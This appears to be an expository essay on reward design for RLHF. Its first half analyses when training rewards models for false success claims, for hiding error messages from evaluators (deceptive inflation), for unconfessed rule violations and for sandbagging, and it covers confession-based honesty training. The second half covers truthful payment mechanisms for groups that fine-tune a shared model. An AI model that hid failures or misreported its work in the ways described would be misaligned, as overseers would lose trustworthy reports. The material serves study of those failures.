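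Rewarding admissions of failure more also reduces Δ, but it weakens the incentive to do the task. Suppose the model succeeds at a hard task 1% of the time before training and falsely claims success in 1% of its failures. The evaluator never catches false claims, so real and falsely claimed successes both get a reward of 1. If an admission gets 0.5, the trained model succeeds 38% of the time, falsely claims success 37% of the time and admits failure 25% of the time. If false claims were impossible, it would succeed 60% of the time. If the provider instead sets the reward for an admission to 1, the incentive to make false claims disappears, but every output gets the same reward, so training changes nothing and the success rate stays at 1%.

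### How far the likeness to groups goes

A group can gain by misreporting its reward model, and a policy by making a false claim, because the objective rewards a report's effect whether or not the report is true. The group's true reward model exists before training and stays fixed, so its report is false if it differs from that model. A policy has no fixed private preference to misreport, because training changes whatever tendencies it has. Its report is false if it misdescribes what happened, which somebody can sometimes check.

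The KL penalty also has opposite effects on misreporting by a group and by the policy. A group exaggerates to offset the penalty because it does not bear the penalty itself. The policy's training objective includes the penalty, so a larger λ keeps the policy's rate of false reports closer to its starting rate.

The provider also cannot charge the policy a payment. A group has money that it values separately from the trained model, but a "fine" on the policy is just a lower reward. The fine changes Δ only if the evaluator can tell which reports to penalize.

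### Evaluators who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models RLHF when evaluators cannot see everything. The evaluator sees some observations, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and compares episodes by their expected true reward under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with unlimited data it learns how good each episode looks to the evaluator.

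In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can run the installation with a command that hides error messages, which costs a further r if the installation fails. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped once the driver was installed. The evaluator believes with probability p_H that such a log conceals a failure, so it looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). A visible failure is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore earns

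Δ = 5 − p_H(5 + r)

more than showing it, which is positive whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure before hiding stops paying. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the learned behaviour switched at exactly the predicted threshold.

Suppose p_H is 0.5, r is 1 and half of all installations succeed. The policy that hides errors has an apparent value of 4.5 but a true value of 3. The policy that shows errors has an apparent and true value of 3.5. RLHF selects the policy that hides errors because its apparent value is higher.

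To describe such failures, Lang and colleagues measure how much the evaluator overestimates episodes on average, E⁺, and how much the evaluator underestimates them, E⁻. Let J be a policy's true expected value and J_obs its expected value as it looks to the evaluator. They define two kinds of failure relative to a comparison policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher. The policy looks better while the evaluator overestimates it more.
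- *Overjustification* means that E⁻ is lower and J is lower. The policy corrects the evaluator's underestimates at the cost of doing worse.

Overjustification can occur when an agent installs the Python package NumPy. A successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator dislikes long logs. If the evaluator believes a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success, RLHF trains the agent to produce a long log anyway. If the evaluator puts the chance at 90%, RLHF trains the agent to skip the installation, because a silent log already looks like success.

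Their main theorem takes the truly optimal policy as the comparison, instead of the model before training. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If the RLHF optimum is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not an RLHF optimum, then the RLHF optimum must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

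E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J.

The RLHF optimum has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. Since E⁺ − E⁻ equals this difference, the RLHF optimum must also have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

The theorem concerns maximisation without a KL penalty, but much of the argument survives one. Let π_obs maximise J_obs − λKL, and let π_true maximise J − λKL. Each policy scores at least as well as the other on its own objective. Adding the two inequalities cancels the KL terms and leaves

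J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs) ≥ J_obs(π_true) − J(π_true).

At the same λ, training on what evaluators see never produces a smaller gap between apparent and true value than training on true value does. A stronger penalty can reduce how much the gap grows by keeping both policies close to π0.

Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this assumption unrealistic. Such an evaluator would read a silent log as a failure if the agent always hid its errors. The researchers also tested a version of RLHF that accounts for the evaluator's limited view. It found the truly optimal policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, but it required an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. In the fourth case, the comparisons did not contain enough information to identify the right behaviour.

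Their analysis leaves out statements the model makes directly to the evaluator, such as an assurance that an investment is growing. The odds formula covers those statements because it depends only on the reward each output earns. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which RLHF with partly informed or hurried evaluators produced misleading language models.

### Claims that no check can confirm

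Automatic checks replace human evaluators on many tasks, but they leave some claims unchecked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a model that has to judge whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which no finite set of tests can prove. Suppose the provider pays b for "correct" without checking and r for a valid counterexample, and the model's counterexamples are valid with probability p. On a buggy program, the false verdict earns b and an honest attempt earns pr on average, so

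Δ = b − pr.

The experiments used GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In any group that contains both honest and false verdicts, training pushes towards the false verdict exactly when Δ is positive. Seven conditions tested this threshold, covering program checking, a logic task and school mathematics. No run with pr above b collapsed, where collapse means ending with 20% or fewer honest verdicts.

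Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because training raised p quickly enough to make Δ negative. Control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so better counterexamples received no extra reward. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the checked runs stayed honest and two ended undecided, while all nine control runs collapsed. The odds formula misses this effect because it treats Δ as fixed.

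The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training the model to call correct programs "correct" made it more likely to say the same of buggy ones, so in runs just above the threshold the model became less honest before it recovered. Rewarding counterexamples too heavily caused the opposite error. When pr was three times b, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74%.

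A false report can also understate what the model can do. If the penalty for a wrong answer is large enough, "I don't know" earns more reward on average than answering, even on questions the model usually gets right. The mathematics model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so its break-even penalty is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times the reward for a right answer.

The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, and many of the thresholds come from single runs. The sign of Δ seems to be a sound first check on a reward design, but these experiments don't establish how well it predicts the behaviour of much larger models.

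### Rewarding the self-report separately

When a provider uses a single reward, rewarding admissions of failure also weakens the incentive to succeed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this conflict. After the model gives its main answer, a system message asks for a second output, the confession. It lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. The model therefore loses no reward by admitting a failure, and failing at the task does not increase the main answer's reward.

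The separate reward model can also make mistakes. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that an honest confession can still earn the most reward. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest solution passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time. Training then favours the trick. A false confession that denies the trick might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but a model that confesses honestly can easily show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that evidence with probability v, the advantage of a false confession is 0.5 − v, which is negative once v exceeds 0.5. With v = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a false confession by e^(−4) ≈ 0.018.

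OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have left about 9% of its violations unreported.

In a further test, a weak judge scored both the main answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label sentences with the required word count even when the sentences had a different number of words, and the judge's accuracy on the main answers fell. Yet the model came to confess nearly 100% of its failures. This is good evidence for Barak and colleagues' argument when a failure is easy to point out, but weaker evidence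 when the model could not easily prove the failure.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions after training more often stated plainly that it had failed an objective, where earlier ones had expressed uncertainty. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In most missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. The tests provoked misbehaviour in the main answer but did not specifically reward false confessions, so some of the improvement may reflect more thorough reports rather than a weaker tendency to lie.

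Confessions reveal misbehaviour but do not prevent it, because the policy is still rewarded for a false claim in the main answer. They also follow a fixed format, so they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

Even with separate rewards, training one behaviour can affect the other, because both outputs come from the same network. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model answers, so training the reporter cannot change the main answers. But the adapter works on top of the main model, so further training the main model on the task could still change the reporter's output.

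## Can payments make the truth the best report?

Payments can make the truth the best report for any objective that adds up the groups' rewards and subtracts a penalty. The provider charges each group for the loss its presence causes to the rest of the objective. Sun and colleagues call this the affine maximiser payment. The guarantee holds only if groups value the model in money, act separately and take part under one name each.

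### Working out the charge

Let H_i(π) be the objective without group i's own term:

H_i(π) = Σ_{j≠i} w_j E_π[r_j'(x)] − λ KL(π‖π0).

The provider trains one policy, π*, on all the reports and another, π₋ᵢ, on all the reports except group i's. It then charges group i

p_i = H_i(π₋ᵢ) − H_i(π*).

The charge is never negative, because π₋ᵢ is the policy that maximises H_i. A group that reports the same reward for every response does not affect training and pays nothing.

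In the running example with equal weights and λ = 0.5, if the provider trains for group 2 alone, group 2 values the model at 0.822 and the penalty is 0.111, so H_1 is 0.7113. When group 1 joins and reports honestly, group 2's valuation falls to 0.576 and the penalty to 0.002, so H_1 is 0.5735. Group 1 pays the difference, about 0.138. The table compares honest reporting with two lies.

| Group 1's report | Its valuation | H_1 | Charge | Utility after the charge |
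|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4, 0), honest | 0.462 | 0.5735 | 0.138 | 0.324 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.478 | 0.5262 | 0.185 | 0.293 |
| Honest rewards, but claims two members | 0.763 | 0.1282 | 0.583 | 0.180 |

Both lies still get group 1 a model it likes better, but the charge rises by more than the valuation.

### Why lying no longer pays

Suppose group i's report leads the provider to train some policy π. After the charge, the group's utility is

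w_i v_i(π) + H_i(π) − H_i(π₋ᵢ).

The first two terms add up to the whole training objective, computed with group i's true rewards and size. The last term does not depend on group i's report. The group therefore wants the provider to maximise the true objective, and an honest report makes the provider do that. This holds whatever the other groups report and for any penalty, including none.

With a KL penalty, it is also possible to calculate what a lie costs. Since π*(x) = π0(x) exp(S(x)/λ)/Z, taking logarithms and averaging over any policy π gives

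λ KL(π‖π*) = λ ln Z − (E_π[S] − λ KL(π‖π0)).

The bracket is the objective's value at π, and λ ln Z is its maximum. A lie that moves the policy from π* to π' therefore lowers the group's objective by λ KL(π'‖π*). For the report (1, 0, 0), this is 0.5 × 0.062 = 0.031, which matches the table. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, which is why small lies lower the objective so little in Sun and colleagues' simulation.

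### Earlier versions of the payment

The affine maximiser payment extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. VCG does not directly cover a penalty that belongs to no participant. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) handles such a term in the exponential mechanism by adding an imaginary player who cares only about entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. For fine-tuning, this player would care only about keeping the policy close to π0, and the payments would then be ordinary VCG payments.

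Huang and Kannan (2012) worked out such payments for the exponential mechanism in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*. If the reference model is uniform and every group has weight 1, their price formula gives the same charges as the affine maximiser payment, with λ = 2/ε for privacy level ε. As ε goes to infinity, privacy disappears and their mechanism becomes VCG, just as the KL-regularised objective becomes pure reward maximisation when λ goes to zero.

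Huang and Kannan's mechanism is private and truthful, but the bills can still leak information because group 1's charge depends on group 2's report. They suggest adding random noise to each bill, with a standard deviation on the order of 1/ε. This doesn't affect the incentives of a group that cares only about its average bill. In the running example, however, λ = 0.5 corresponds to ε = 4, so the noise would be around 0.25, which is larger than the charge of 0.138.

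### Is it worth joining?

Sun and colleagues prove that an honest group never ends up with negative utility. Their proof also implies the stronger result that an honest group's utility is at least w_i v_i(π₋ᵢ), its valuation of the model that the provider would have trained without it. This holds because the policy π* scores at least as well as π₋ᵢ on the full objective. In the running example, group 1 has a utility of 0.324 if it joins, and it would value the model trained for group 2 alone at only 0.211.

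The guarantee of non-negative utility depends on rewards being non-negative. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, study advertisers who pay to influence a chatbot's replies, under the same KL-regularised objective. In their setting, an advertiser's reward can be negative, and an advertiser that stays out may still be harmed by an unfavourable reply. They explain why no truthful mechanism that reaches the optimal policy can protect every advertiser from a loss. Their own mechanism protects an advertiser from a loss, on average, if its reward is non-negative for every candidate reply.

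A hospital may also have a better alternative than staying out, such as using the reference model without fine-tuning. In the running example, group 2 pays 0.172 and has a value of 0.404 left after the payment. The two groups valued the reference model at 0.467 and 0.567, so both would be better off without the service. Together they pay 0.310, although training raises their total valuation by only 0.005.

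The provider can fix this by using the reference model π0 in place of π₋ᵢ in the formula. Reporting honestly remains each group's best choice, because π0 does not depend on what anyone reports. Every honest group also ends up at least as well off as it would be with the reference model. In the running example, group 1 receives 0.007 and group 2 pays 0.007, and the payments almost cancel. With more groups, the provider usually pays out more than it collects, because it credits each group with nearly the whole improvement in the objective.

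### How much choice the provider has

The provider can add a fee or refund to each group's charge without affecting incentives, as long as the amount depends only on the other groups' reports. *Payment equivalence* means that any two payment rules that make a training rule strategyproof differ, for each group, only by such an amount.

For two similar reports, t and t', a group whose true preferences are t must not gain by reporting t', and vice versa. These two conditions set a lower and an upper limit on the difference between the charges for the two reports. The gap between the limits is the change in the policy's probabilities multiplied by the change in the weighted rewards, summed over responses, so it is tiny when both changes are small. By moving from one report to another in many small steps, we can determine the difference between their charges exactly.

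Group sizes complicate the argument because they are whole numbers and can't change in small steps. Sun and colleagues get around this with a report that gives every response the same reward. This report leads to the same policy whatever size the group claims, so the charge must also be the same, or the group would claim whichever size was cheaper. Any two reports can therefore be linked through this one. The proof requires the training rule to respond continuously to the reports, a condition that the KL and chi-squared penalties satisfy.

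Sun and colleagues use payment equivalence to show that the provider has little freedom in setting payments. A payment rule that never pays a group can never charge less than the affine maximiser payment, because a group that reports equal rewards would otherwise receive money. If honest groups must also never lose by joining, then in some situations the rule cannot charge noticeably more either. In the proof, one group likes only a response that the reference model almost never gives, and the others prefer the alternative. That group gets almost nothing from the model, so the provider cannot add a noticeable fee.

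In other situations the provider can charge more. When group 2 reports (0, 0.7, 1) in the running example, the provider could add a flat fee of up to 0.207 to group 1's usual charge, and no admissible honest group in group 1's place would end up below zero.

### Which training rules payments can fix

Payments can make a rule strategyproof only if the rule satisfies cyclic (or cycle) monotonicity, the condition that An and Du mention. Fix the other groups' reports, and let V(t, s) be the valuation that a group of true type t gets by reporting s, where a type is a reward model together with a size. Payments p work if V(t, t) − p(t) ≥ V(t, s) − p(s) for every t and s. Now take a loop of types t_1, t_2, …, t_k and back to t_1, in which each type considers posing as the next. If we add up the conditions, the payments cancel, leaving

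Σ_j [V(t_j, t_j) − V(t_j, t_{j+1})] ≥ 0.

Payments can make the truth the best report only if, before payments are counted, the total losses from each type posing as the next outweigh the total gains around every loop of types. Sun and colleagues cite Rochet's 1987 theorem that this condition is also sufficient.

Additive objectives always satisfy this condition. The policy trained for type t_j maximises that type's valuation plus H_i, and H_i is the same function for every type. Replacing this policy with the one trained for t_{j+1} therefore cannot increase that sum. When we add the inequalities for all types in the loop, the H_i terms cancel, leaving the condition.

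Max-min and Nash welfare are not additive, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether payments can make the truth the best report under them. An example with two types shows that payments cannot do so under the maximum rule when there is no divergence penalty. Group 2 reports rewards of (0, 0.7, 1) for A, B and C, and the groups have equal weights. Group 1 is either demanding, with rewards (1, 0.75, 0.5), or easygoing, with rewards (1, 1, 0.7). Max-min gives B 91% of the time to the demanding type and 50% to the easygoing type, while Nash welfare gives it 67% and 50%. C gets the rest in every case. Both types prefer B to C, but the easygoing type does so by more (0.3 against 0.25), so any extra charge for a demanding report that is high enough to stop the easygoing type from making one would lead the demanding type to report that it is easygoing.

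| Objective | Easygoing type's gain from posing as demanding | Demanding type's loss from posing as easygoing |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.123 | 0.102 |
| Nash welfare | 0.050 | 0.042 |

Under max-min, the provider has to charge at least 0.123 more for the demanding report to keep the easygoing type honest. But at that price the demanding type would pose as easygoing, because it would lose only 0.102 by doing so. The same contradiction arises under Nash welfare. A weak enough KL penalty barely changes these numbers, so it does not remove the contradiction. The example does not show whether payments can make the truth the best report under strong penalties or the sum rule.

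### Errors in the rewards and in the training

The provider may not read a group's rewards exactly. Sun and colleagues prove that if the reward model it uses differs from the reported one by at most ε on any response, a group can gain at most 2w_iε by misreporting. With ε = 0.01 and a weight of 1, this bound is 0.02, which is more than the 0.016 that group 1 gains from its best lie when there are no payments.

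Under a KL penalty, the cost formula gives a much tighter bound. The error changes the weighted total by at most w_iε for any response, so the logarithm of the ratio between the resulting policy and π* varies over a range of at most 2w_iε/λ. The divergence between two such policies is at most one eighth of the squared range. An honest group therefore loses at most

w_i²ε²/(2λ)

because of the error, and no lie can gain it more than that. In the running example with ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0001. Both bounds require the error to be small on every response, whereas a learned reward model can be badly wrong about unusual ones.

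Training may also stop short of the best policy. If training always ends within δ of the objective's maximum, an honest group loses at most δ, so it can gain at most δ by lying. But nobody knows δ for a real training run. Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG for their setting because it guarantees honesty only if the provider finds the exact optimum.

Their own mechanism, MOSAIC, does not fine-tune a model at all. It generates a limited number of candidate replies, asks each advertiser for its rewards on those replies, and picks one at random with probabilities given by the KL formula. This is the exact optimum for the candidates at hand, so honest reporting is best however few there are. An honest advertiser's expected utility, with weight 1, is

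τ ln Σ_j π₋ᵢ(y_j) exp(r_i(y_j)/τ),

where the y_j are the candidates and τ plays the role of λ. If the candidates are A, B and C from the running example, the formula gives group 1 the same 0.324 as before.

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with Llama-2-7B on 50 user queries, each repeated 25 times, with two advertisers per query. When they prompted the generator with short descriptions of the advertisers, four candidates came closer to the optimal distribution than 20 from the plain reference model. But the advertisers write these descriptions themselves, and the proof of honesty takes the candidates as given, so it does not cover an advertiser that slants its description to get better candidates. The platform can, however, check the descriptions for accuracy.

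### Extra training runs and two shortcuts

The affine maximiser payment requires an extra training run for each group, to find out which model the provider would have trained without that group. With ten groups, the provider trains eleven models to deliver one. Sun and colleagues propose two methods that need less computation.

The first replaces π₋ᵢ with whichever checkpoint from the main run scores highest on H_i. This needs no extra training and keeps charges non-negative, but the checkpoints depend on group i's report, so honesty is no longer guaranteed. Sun and colleagues accept this and argue that the dependence is too complex to exploit in practice.

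This shortcut is easy to exploit in the running example. Suppose training moves the policy gradually from π0 to π* and the provider saves every step. If group 1 is honest, H_1 rises throughout the run, so the final model is the best checkpoint and group 1 pays nothing and keeps its valuation of 0.462. If it reports 0.3 for B instead of 0.4, all three totals are equal, so the policy never leaves π0. Group 1 still pays nothing but keeps 0.467. The gain of 0.005 is more than a quarter of what its best lie gains without payments. Real training runs are less predictable, but the example shows that the shortcut can reward a simple lie.

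The second shortcut trains without group i but stops early. Group i's report has no influence on this run, so the truth remains its best report. However, the charge may be too low, or even negative. If the provider stops halfway in the running example, at the policy that a penalty strength of 1 would produce, an honest group 1 pays 0.110 instead of 0.138. If the provider stops before the first step, the policy is still the reference model, and the result is the small refund described earlier. The second shortcut seems better than the first because it makes the charge inaccurate without giving groups a reason to lie.

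### Collusion and false identities

The proof covers only one group misreporting at a time, so it doesn't rule out a profitable joint lie. Suppose two research hospitals share group 1's rewards and face one children's hospital, all with weight 1. If everyone is honest, each research hospital values the model at 0.763, pays 0.144 and keeps 0.62. If both research hospitals claim two members, each values the model at 0.978, pays 0.143 and keeps 0.84, while the children's hospital's valuation falls from 0.26 to 0.02. The payments hardly change because each research hospital pays only for the harm its report adds to what the other's report already causes.

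Such a deal is hard to enforce, since the truth is each hospital's best report whatever the other does. A research hospital keeps 0.86 if it secretly reports its true size while its partner lies, but only 0.55 if it lies while its partner is honest. The reward for breaking the deal is small, though, so hospitals that trust each other might stick to it. Huang and Kannan mention that differential privacy also gives some protection against collusion, but the guarantee weakens as the colluders' combined weight grows relative to λ.

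A single group can get the benefit of collusion by registering twice. If group 1 in the original example poses as two research hospitals, it gets the same model as when it claims two members, but the two identities together pay 0.288 instead of 0.583. After payment, it is left with 0.475, compared with 0.324 if it reports honestly. With ten identities, it gets its favourite response almost every time and pays about 0.0001 in total. The payments therefore protect against inflated head counts but not duplicate registrations, so the provider has to check identities, which is easy with hospitals but much harder with anonymous online labellers.

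### When rewards are not money

The payment formula treats one unit of reward as worth one unit of money to each member. But normalisation sets the scale of the rewards, and that scale need not match anyone's willingness to pay. Suppose each unit of reward is worth two units of money to group 1. An honest report leaves it with 2 × 0.462 − 0.138 = 0.786, but claiming two members leaves it with 2 × 0.763 − 0.583 = 0.943. The claimed size then reflects willingness to pay, so a rich hospital gets more influence than a poor one with the same number of patients. Verifying sizes would prevent this. Group 1 could still shade its report for B, but would gain only about 0.002.

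*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) applies a VCG-style charge to labellers, who each report the probability that each answer is the best. In its example, one labeller gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while all the others give 0.2 and 0.8. The provider takes the lowest probability reported for each answer and rescales the two to sum to 1, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. If the first labeller instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result is the 0.6 and 0.4 that this labeller wanted.

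To prevent such lies, the paper combines the labellers' opinions into the result with the smallest total distance from them, and charges each labeller for the distance that their report adds for the others. It proves that each labeller then does best by reporting honestly. The proof assumes that each labeller's dissatisfaction, measured in money, equals their distance from the result under the provider's chosen measure, which isn't true of a labeller who simply wants the first answer to win.

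The paper suggests that a government agency could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could deduct them from labellers' pay. Deductions are plausible for paid labellers, who would receive a smaller fee instead of a bill. Charging patients, volunteers or a clinic with no budget is harder to justify. Giving them tokens to pay with does not solve the problem unless the tokens have another use, because a group with nothing else to spend them on would ignore the charge and exaggerate as before.

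A provider can exempt groups that cannot pay without weakening the other groups' incentives, since honesty is best for a paying group whatever the others report. An exempt group still has a reason to exaggerate, but under a KL penalty and the maximum rule it can gain at most w_i/(16λ) by misreporting its rewards. Exempting a small clinic therefore does little harm, provided someone checks its size. For a large group that cannot pay, the provider has to accept the exaggeration or use a rule without payments, which usually means giving up good compromises.
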